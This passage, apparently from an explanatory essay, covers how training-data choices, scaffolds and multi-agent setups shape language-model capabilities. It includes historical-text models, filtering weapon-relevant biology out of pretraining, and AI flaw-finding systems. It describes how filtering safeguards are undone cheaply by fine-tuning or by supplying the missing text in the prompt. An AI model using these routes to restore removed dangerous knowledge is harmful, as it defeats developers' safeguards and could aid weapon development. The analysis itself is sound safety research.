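Models like Talkie and TypewriterLM are also experiments on culture, because their makers choose which culture the model gets by choosing its training text. Luo and colleagues compared several of these models with modern ones on ARC, a set of school science questions with easy and hard versions, and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing scores about 25%.

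| Model | Training text | Weights | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

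Qwen3-4B beats every historical model in the table despite being smaller than two of them. But modern developers also have far more text to work with, and it is cleaner, so the table cannot separate the effect of the text's date from the effects of its quantity and quality.

For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and the same amount of training computation, but trained it on web pages. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number skills. It did much worse on knowledge, though the gap roughly halved when the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Poor scans probably explain part of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text that conventional software had transcribed from old pages as from human transcriptions of the same pages, and simple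 cleaning raised this to 70%. So the choice of culture seems to affect a model's knowledge much more than its basic language and number skills.

The team also tested whether Talkie could go beyond its culture by learning to program. They showed it a few examples of Python, a language created decades after 1930, and gave it 100 tries at each new problem. It solved a few, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The historical models improve slowly at this as they get larger, but remain far behind models trained on code.

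Keeping later culture out was difficult because archives contain wrong dates and old books often have modern introductions and footnotes. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the current one knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later training can also introduce modern culture. Levine and colleagues used a Claude model to judge Talkie's answers, and after this training the earlier version wrote in the numbered-list style of modern websites. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring each example answer used in training to come from a passage in a document written before 1913, and to use only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

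Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 would be much cheaper, but it would leave the model's weights unchanged. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a survey of historical models, warns that such an instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to a question only through cause and effect.

### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

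In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested testing for general AI by training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would also be a good test of the library view, because the training text would not contain the theory.

The first attempts have mostly failed. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), summarises a report in *Nature* on several of them. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it experimental findings such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the lift thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is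 close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually just imitated the physics writing of its period.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks the failure is more fundamental. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, from induction, which finds rules in many observations, and abduction, which invents an explanation. Einstein had very little data to suggest that a new theory of gravity was needed, so induction could not have produced it. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it cannot make the "jump" to them. The GPT-5.2 formula is consistent with these limits, since the model used induction to find a pattern in simple cases and deduction to prove it.

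Other evidence is mixed. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to Zhang, the model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system instead of finding the single law that governed them all. But in May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, which Mullainathan regards as real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions. The system also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

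The historical models are too weak to settle this. GPT-1900 scores no better than chance on hard school science questions, so we shouldn't expect it to discover relativity, even if language models in general could. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the systems that now prove new theorems. If it did succeed, a single modern footnote in its training data could have given the answer away. Even without such a leak, the model would have depended on culture for its learning, since it would have started with the physics and geometry of 1911.

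### Filtering out a dangerous subject

A developer can remove a subject from the training text, just as they can remove a time period. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and tested them on a harmless stand-in, a public set of questions on related biology.

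Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list of telltale terms, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 relevant papers. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A looser version used a second program in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would have dropped. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

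A test-taker who always picks the longest answer gets 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. These models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

Filtering also worked in later experiments, which suggest that it works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data while trying to preserve the rest of biology. They filtered individual tokens because a model can learn from fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Their filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only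 as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models benefit even from text that looks like junk, so filtering too much may remove useful text. Filtering is also a poor way to change behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works better for removing exact knowledge, which comes from a few documents, than for removing general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require exact knowledge.

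Models can also recover part of a missing subject from related subjects. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of words, and left out the proteins of viruses. As the filtered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they got better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with 36% of the improvement seen in unfiltered models. That improvement must have come from what they learned from the proteins of other organisms.

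### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, or *fine-tune* it, on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues did this for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models that had learned the subject and then had that knowledge suppressed. Even further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles weakened the suppression, but it did not teach the filtered models the subject.

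Undoing the filtering costs little money, though. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50 in computing. Their own protein models regained what filtering had removed for $47 to $79 of computing time, even at the largest size. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000, which measures how little the model has learned, because such a model may still learn quickly from the right text.

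In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made medical knowledge harder to restore by mixing ordinary pretraining with steps that deliberately made the model worse at medical text. At one billion weights, a model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but filtering alone takes little training to undo, so 20 times as much may still be feasible.

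O'Brien and colleagues expect the text itself to be harder to get. Preparing the test questions and papers used in *Deep Ignorance* cost over $200,000, and material on real weapons might be even harder to assemble. If this is right, the safeguard depends mainly on how scarce the text is outside the model. Viral protein sequences were much easier to get, because Maiwald and colleagues already had the ones they had removed.

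### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

An attacker may be able to supply missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary. They lacked the facts but could still read a passage and use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still gain it through online search.

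Adding the suppression procedure to a filtered model prevented it from using the summaries, but every defence failed when the team combined fine-tuning with the text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the text could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. This is reasonable when one page contains the whole answer, as in their test, but less reassuring for work that requires finding and combining many sources, which the test did not measure.

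In the notation used earlier, filtering changes the model *m*, and a passage in the prompt changes the outside data *d*. Filtering lowers performance a great deal when *d* is empty and much less when *d* contains the missing text. It moves the capability from the weights to the environment, where a search engine or a helpful user can supply the missing text. A developer can prevent this by also controlling what reaches the model, but nobody can control the inputs to a model whose weights are public. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can restore the capability for chosen users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, while everyone else uses the same model without it.

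## What tools and scaffolds add to a model

On its own, a language model takes in text or images and produces text. It can't open a file, run a program or keep notes from one day to the next unless a scaffold does this for it. A published score for an agent therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and working out how much each contributed takes some care.

### One turn of the agent loop

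Suppose someone asks an agent to find a security flaw in a program. The scaffold first assembles the *context*, the text that the model will read. It contains the instructions, the task, a description of each tool and a record of the work so far. The record is essential because the model's weights do not change during the job, so the model can use information from earlier steps only if the scaffold includes it in the context.

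The model then replies with a final answer or a request to use a tool. A request names the tool and its inputs in a fixed format, for example a file reader with a file name and a range of lines. The scaffold finds the request in the reply, checks it against its own rules and runs the tool. It adds the result, such as lines of code or an error message, to the record, and the next turn begins. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) limited each stage of a search to 20 turns, 30 tool calls, 250,000 input tokens and 15 minutes.

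Long jobs soon produce more text than a model can read at once. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) deleted the oldest tool results once the record passed 200,000 tokens. Other scaffolds have the model write a summary. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the security researcher Niels Provos describes using a journal on disk that agents can add to but not rewrite. A coordinating agent reads the journal, but never the program's code, and chooses which specialised agent to start next. Each agent starts with an empty context and loads what it needs from disk.

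Because the record was outside the model, Provos could change models without changing anything else. He replaced Anthropic's models with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, and GLM 5.1 found a flaw that had been in a widely used library for eighteen years. But a model still has to be able to use the record, and a smaller one, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, could not run the workflow at all.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists the choices a scaffold's designer makes about how to build the context, call tools, read the model's requests, retry, summarise and stop. A run can fail at any of these points. The scaffold may misread a request, drop a detail that the model needs later, or stop a run that is nearly finished, as happened with some of the Lean proofs described earlier. Tools and hosting companies can also cause faults. During Starace's experiment, Anthropic's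 page-fetching tool sent an error code that the client software couldn't read. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes hosting companies that returned empty or cut-off replies. Counting such runs as wrong answers underestimates the model.

Other failures come from the model itself. David and Gervais found that models searching for security flaws often committed early to something that looked suspicious and never reached the flaw they were supposed to find.

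### Separating the model from the scaffold

One score for one model in one scaffold can't show what each contributed. The remedy is to *cross* them, which means running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Here is an invented example:

| | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Gain from scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Stronger model | 40 | 85 | 45 |
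| Gain from stronger model | 20 | 35 | |

The scaffold adds 30 points to the weaker model and 45 to the stronger one. Moving from the weaker model alone to the stronger model with the scaffold gains 65 points. If the model improves first, it accounts for 20 of those points and the scaffold for 45. If the scaffold is added first, it accounts for 30 and the model for 35. Averaging over both orders gives the model (20 + 35)/2 = 27.5 points and the scaffold (45 + 30)/2 = 37.5. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value. It divides the total fairly, but it doesn't show that 15 of the points (85 − 50 − 40 + 20) appear only when the stronger model and the scaffold are combined.

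*MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a version for any number of models and scaffolds. It treats each score as a sum:

*y* = μ + α + β + γ + ε

where μ is the average of all scores, α is how far the model's own average lies from μ, β is the same for the scaffold, γ is what remains for that particular pair, and ε is the difference between one run and the next. In the invented example μ is 48.75. The scaffold moves a score up or down by 18.75, the model by 13.75 and the pairing by 3.75. Researchers usually square these numbers to get shares of the variance, which come to 63%, 34% and 3%. The 15-point bonus has almost vanished, so a small share for pairing in a real study does not mean that the choice of pair is unimportant.

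Which model benefits more from a scaffold also depends on how the gain is measured. The scaffold multiplied the weaker model's score by 2.5 and the stronger one's by about 2.1, so the weaker model gained more in relative terms but fewer points. People who disagree about which models benefit most are sometimes measuring the gain differently.

The shares also depend on which models and scaffolds a study includes. Adding a very old model raises the models' share even if the scaffolds stay the same. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents and attributed 53% of the variance in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the pairing. But when a scaffold has run with only one model, the data can't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Among runs where every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models, the shares were 81%,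 14% and 5%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also found that models mattered more. Across its benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison run from Princeton. After they controlled for the benchmark and the price of each run, scaffolds explained more of the differences in performance than models did. But most of the scaffolds in their data ran on only one benchmark. Controlling for price probably also removes part of the difference between models, since better models tend to cost more. The runs that test each model with each scaffold are stronger evidence, and in those the model matters most.

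### The same model in different scaffolds

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The team gave the models standard scaffolds to make the comparison fair. The standard scaffold was CORE-Agent for CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and has to reproduce the results. In December 2025 the team published a correction, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, after the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Claude Code gave much better results than CORE-Agent.

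| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four models in one scaffold and the worst in the other. This reversal is much larger than the one in the Japanese financial exams, and it shows that a test that seems fair can rank models in the wrong order if it uses only one scaffold. The better scaffold was also cheaper. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists a cost of $87 for running Opus 4.5, while its *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists $169 with CORE-Agent. The second page also lists a general-purpose scaffold in which the model scored only 33%.

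Correcting grading mistakes then raised the score from 78% to 95%. In several tasks, Opus 4.5 had used a valid method that the test's designers did not expect, and the automatic grader had marked it wrong. Nobody had noticed these mistakes when the best agents scored about 20%.

Starace ran a more controlled comparison and registered his predictions in advance. He tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a plain loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the three roles. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points.

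The 28-point gap for Opus excludes the attempts that the page-fetching fault spoiled, and counting them as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. The plain loop also had a somewhat different set of tools, so the loop itself may not explain the whole gap. On the harder questions, agents in the plain loop made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, while those in the other two setups made 9 and 6. After a failed tool call, agents in the plain loop reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for the three roles and 51% for the written plan.

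On coding tests, the differences are often smaller. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a difference of 9.5 points for Opus 4.5 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. These differences are still larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as real progress from one model to another.

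A scaffold can also make a model much worse. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested reasoning over long texts. One task was to find the odd one out in a collection of memos. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% on this task without a scaffold, 100% in one scaffold and 10% in another. The scaffold that raised the score to 100% lowered the model's score on a different task from 58% to 42%. Extra computation does not reliably help either. Kapoor and Stroebl found that telling models to reason for longer reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons.

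### Compute-equivalent gain

Points on a test are hard to compare with other kinds of progress. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues introduced a common unit for improvements made after training, *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to raise performance by the same amount. If a model scores 30 alone and 45 with a scaffold, and would need ten times as much pretraining compute to score 45 alone, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 10.

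According to Gundlach and colleagues, the 2023 study found gains of 10 to 100 for some techniques. LATS, a scaffold that searches through several courses of action, had a gain of about 10. These figures come from much simpler agents than today's, so they are mainly of historical interest. The measure also assumes that more pretraining could have produced the same improvement. If a question depends on a file that someone wrote this morning, no amount of pretraining will supply the answer, so the gain has no finite value.

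Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of scaffolds by price instead. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold built for one benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving would equal roughly two years of that progress. Most scaffold changes had much smaller effects, and on GAIA the same change helped some models and hurt others.

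### Small models and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of the Mythos models described above, and withheld it from everyone else because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Its discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD. Critics soon asked whether a cheap model in a good scaffold could have done the same, in which case restricting Mythos Preview would achieve little.

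Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around the model matters more than the model. He works for AISLE, which has its own flaw-finding system, so he has an interest in that conclusion. He gave eight small or inexpensive models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, with some background on how the function worked. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model explained it fully.

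A reader then pointed out that one of the models also flagged the repaired version of the FreeBSD code as flawed. Fort tested six models three times each on the repaired code, and only one correctly classified it as safe every time. Three classified it as unsafe every time. Such false alarms are a serious weakness in a real search. If one function in 1,000 has a flaw, a model that finds every flaw but wrongly flags 10% of sound functions will raise about 100 false alarms for each real discovery.

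Fort's test also left out much of the search, because someone had already picked out the right function. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, another security company, gave five models the whole file, with eight attempts each. None found either flaw correctly and completely. When the company gave them only the relevant function, the better models identified the FreeBSD flaw on all eight attempts. A scaffold that narrows the search can therefore contribute a great deal, but it has to do so without being given the answer.

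David and Gervais kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model. For each of six flaws linked to Mythos, they gave each model the right file and three attempts. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The paper's identifier for the Claude model is dated May 2025, which suggests that the experiment used a much older model. Anthropic's search involved many more attempts, so the low scores don't show that these models could never find the flaws.

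Complete systems built on cheaper models find real flaws. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a scaffold that used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had already reported. This took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), AISLE found six of 18 newly disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. These counts do not control for how long or how hard each system searched.

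*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) has the best measurements. It tested 24 combinations of models and agent software on a real program whose flaws had not been published, so models could not remember the answers. Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, found an average of 96 confirmed flaws per run at $0.37 each. GPT-5.5 found 86.5 at $1.25 each. Gemma 4, which is slightly larger than Qwen 3.8 and ran in the same agent software, found only 21. A good scaffold lets some small models compete with expensive ones, but results vary widely between small models.

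That comparison did not include Mythos Preview, whose clearest advantage was in exploiting flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, it scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 (*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them on exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The critics were therefore largely wrong about exploitation. They were largely right about finding flaws, where its advantage was unclear because the companies that used it had also begun spending far more on the search.

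### Whether better models need scaffolds less

Many people expect scaffolds to become less important as models improve, because training can teach a model to do what the scaffold used to do for it. This has already happened with some techniques. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) cites work that trained models to go back and try another path when they reach a dead end, which a scaffold can also make them do. But the paper suggests this may have a limit, because a scaffold divides a hard problem into many easy requests, and a model doing the whole job itself might need to be larger, or to reason for longer, than one that answers the requests separately.

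Several results fit the prediction. In *LongHarness Bench*, the best scaffold raised Qwen 3.8 from 0% to 38.5% but GPT-5.6 Sol only from 60% to 68%. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that also included a map of how the program's functions call each other. The average number of flaws found per run rose from 13 to 25.5 for Gemma 4 and from 30.5 to 42 for GLM 5.1, but stayed at 80 for GPT-5.5. The detailed prompt without the map raised GPT-5.5's average slightly, to 86.5. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each setup was run only twice and scores could shift by a third between runs.

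Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench is a clear exception, since it was the newest model and gained the most from the change of scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models with each of seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. With a lenient standard of success, stronger models' results varied much less between scaffolds (the correlation between strength and variation was −0.73). With a stricter standard, however, the correlation was +0.16, which is close to no relation for ten models.

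Starace's results suggest why the evidence is mixed. He predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A model may stop needing its scaffold for familiar work but need one again for harder work, which people usually give it once it can handle the easier work.

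Training can replace only some of what tools and scaffolds provide. A model can learn to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. It can also do some of a tool's job. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was 94% accurate at predicting what programs would do, without running them. But a model still needs outside sources for anything newer than its training cutoff.

Training may even tie a model more closely to one scaffold. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team suspects Anthropic's 4.5 models did so well in Claude Code because the company had tuned them for it. Gundlach and colleagues think developers will increasingly train models and scaffolds together. A model trained this way could perform very well in its own scaffold but disappoint in others, so a better model would not necessarily depend less on its surroundings.

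Scaffolds can also transfer skill from strong models to weak ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% on four benchmarks when it answered directly. Stronger models then wrote scaffolds for it, and with the best of these it scored higher on all four benchmarks than the full GPT-5.4 did without a scaffold. The method worked best where the stronger model could turn the reasoning into fixed program steps, and less well where the task needed more judgement.

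### Krakauer's view of intelligence and tools

Krakauer's study of test scores, mentioned earlier, ends with a broader claim about where intelligence resides. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. A single general factor accounts for most of the variation if models that do well on one test also do well on the others, and for less if models have different strengths. Its share was 79% for models up to early 2023, then rose to 92% before falling to 80% for models from the middle of 2024 and later to 64%.

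Krakauer attributes the fall to models' use of tools and concludes that intelligence belongs to a person or model together with their tools. He compares testing a modern model without tools to testing a literate person who is not allowed to write anything down.

The samples from the earlier periods are also small, with only 3, 8 and 7 models. Scores for the four models in the last period can vary in at most three independent directions, so the largest factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not run his significance test on the last group, and he found no reliable second factor in the larger groups. A fall from 92% to 77% on five tests, with seven models in each period, is somewhat better evidence that models had become less alike.

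Even a real fall in the correlation between benchmarks would not show that tools caused it. The benchmarks were designed to test models without tools, so they can't measure what tools contributed. Companies had also begun to train models for different specialities, which could lower the correlation. And once most models get nearly full marks on a test, the small differences that remain may have little to do with ability, which weakens the test's correlation with others.

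Crossed experiments are a better test of Krakauer's conclusion, and they support part of it. Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with one scaffold and 78% with another. Both scores are valid, but neither measures the model apart from a scaffold. However, a part can be necessary and still easy to replace, like the wire in Barack and Jaegle's circuit. Models can already write scaffolds for other models, so a scaffold is among the easiest parts of the environment to replace.

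## What other agents and shared knowledge add

A model can easily replace a scaffold by writing a new one, but another agent may be harder to replace if it has information the model lacks or approaches the problem differently. For this reason, some researchers expect most further progress in AI to come from groups of agents, though experiments with such groups have had mixed results.

### The social view and the patchwork hypothesis

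Evans and colleagues base their forecast on their reading of history, in which earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds rather than from better individual brains. They argue that language let people pass on knowledge so that others didn't have to work it out again, and that writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They expect AI agents to organise themselves too, by making copies, giving each copy part of a task and combining the results. They conclude that policies against a single all-powerful machine may target something that never exists.

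In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose the more specific *patchwork AGI hypothesis*. They suggest that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do, could be a network of agents that pass tasks to one another. Each agent would be too limited to count as AGI alone.

Their example is a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the report. Together the four can do an analysis that none of them could do alone.

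Tomašev and colleagues also argue that businesses often choose a cheap model that is good enough over the best one, which creates demand for many specialised agents, and that common communication standards make it easier for these agents to find and hire each other. General capability might then build up slowly across the group, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better way of distributing tasks. It could also go unnoticed, because no single agent would pass a test for it. They therefore propose watching for groups that regularly solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone. A network that hired people for narrow or physical jobs but set its own goals would still count as generally capable, in a weaker sense.

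The financial report is a poor example of what other agents add, because agents B, C and D differ mainly in their tools. One model with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could do all three jobs. The hypothesis is more convincing for agents with different training, private data or permissions, which a single model could not easily combine. The hypothesis also matters less as individual models can do more kinds of work.

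Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, extend the idea to artificial superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They say human groups outperform individuals mainly because people can work in parallel and specialise. Today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, since their "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether copies of one model can achieve more together than the sum of what they achieve separately.

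### Debate inside a single model

A single model may already have some of the advantages of a group. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai et al., 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length before answering, with ordinary models built from the same or closely related base models. Another language model labelled the reasoning they wrote on 8,262 problems. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to ask itself questions and answer them, and 21 points more likely to switch to a different point of view. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own assumptions, while the ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer.

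To test whether this style helps, the team studied a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that occurs with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy over 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the pattern in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

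Kim and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a "society of thought". The name may overstate how social the reasoning is, because strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work, go back after mistakes and set itself smaller goals, as a careful person working alone does. However, the team estimates that those habits account for only about a fifth of the improvement.

Isolating the model would not remove this ability, whatever we call it, because training put it in the weights. But internal debate cannot supply a fact that the model has never learned and cannot work out, and other agents might help with that.

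### Five copies and a message board

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of a model help each other when nobody tells them to. They ran five copies at a time in separate workspaces and gave all five the same eight hidden mathematical functions, but the instructions did not say that the functions were the same. Each function turned six numbers into one, although only three of the six affected the result. For each function, an agent could choose eight sets of inputs and see the outputs. It then had to write code to predict the output for new inputs.

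In one condition the agents had no contact. In the other, one extra sentence in the instructions told them about a shared message board and the tools for reading and posting. The agents were not told to cooperate, and each agent's stated objective was its own average score. The team ran 13 models ten times in each condition.

The score for a function was 1/(1 + MSE), where MSE is the average squared error of the predictions. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting zero every time scores about 0.5.

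| Model | Score without the board | Change with the board | Messages per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | +0.315 | 28.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | +0.113 | 27.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | +0.104 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | +0.023 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | +0.019 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | +0.015 | 6.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | +0.014 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | +0.012 | 4.8 |
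| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | +0.010 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | +0.001 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 0.000 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | −0.006 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | −0.021 | 0 |

Argon scored below Astra and Sol when its copies worked separately, but with the board it reached 0.943, well ahead of both. For a single function, a rise from 0.629 to 0.943 means the average squared error falls from 0.59 to 0.06. Ten of the 13 models gained almost nothing from the board, and four of them never posted a message.

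Argon's advantage seems to have come from planning early. Each agent has eight queries per function, so it sees only eight results if it works alone, but five agents that share everything and avoid repetition can each see 40. In one closely examined run, Astra's agents first shared results after each had used seven of its eight queries per function. Argon's agents asked each other to hold their queries, waited for a few initial tests, and then tried inputs that complemented one another. Fable's agents mostly solved the problems alone and posted summaries at the end, too late to help anyone.

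The team then varied the number of queries per function for five of the models, including Sol and Astra but not Argon. Sol and Astra gained most from the board with 8 or 16 queries. With 32 they gained very little, presumably because each agent already had enough data. With 4 they also gained little, even though they needed help most. They often asked for general advice and rarely noticed that they were working on the same functions. Agents also tended to post more when they had more functions in common.

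The message board adds other agents (*a* in the earlier notation), but much of its benefit probably comes from the extra data (*d*) they supply. That would explain why the benefit disappears when each agent has plenty of data. The extra data doesn't explain all of Argon's lead, because Sol and Astra had access to just as many results from their copies but made less use of them.

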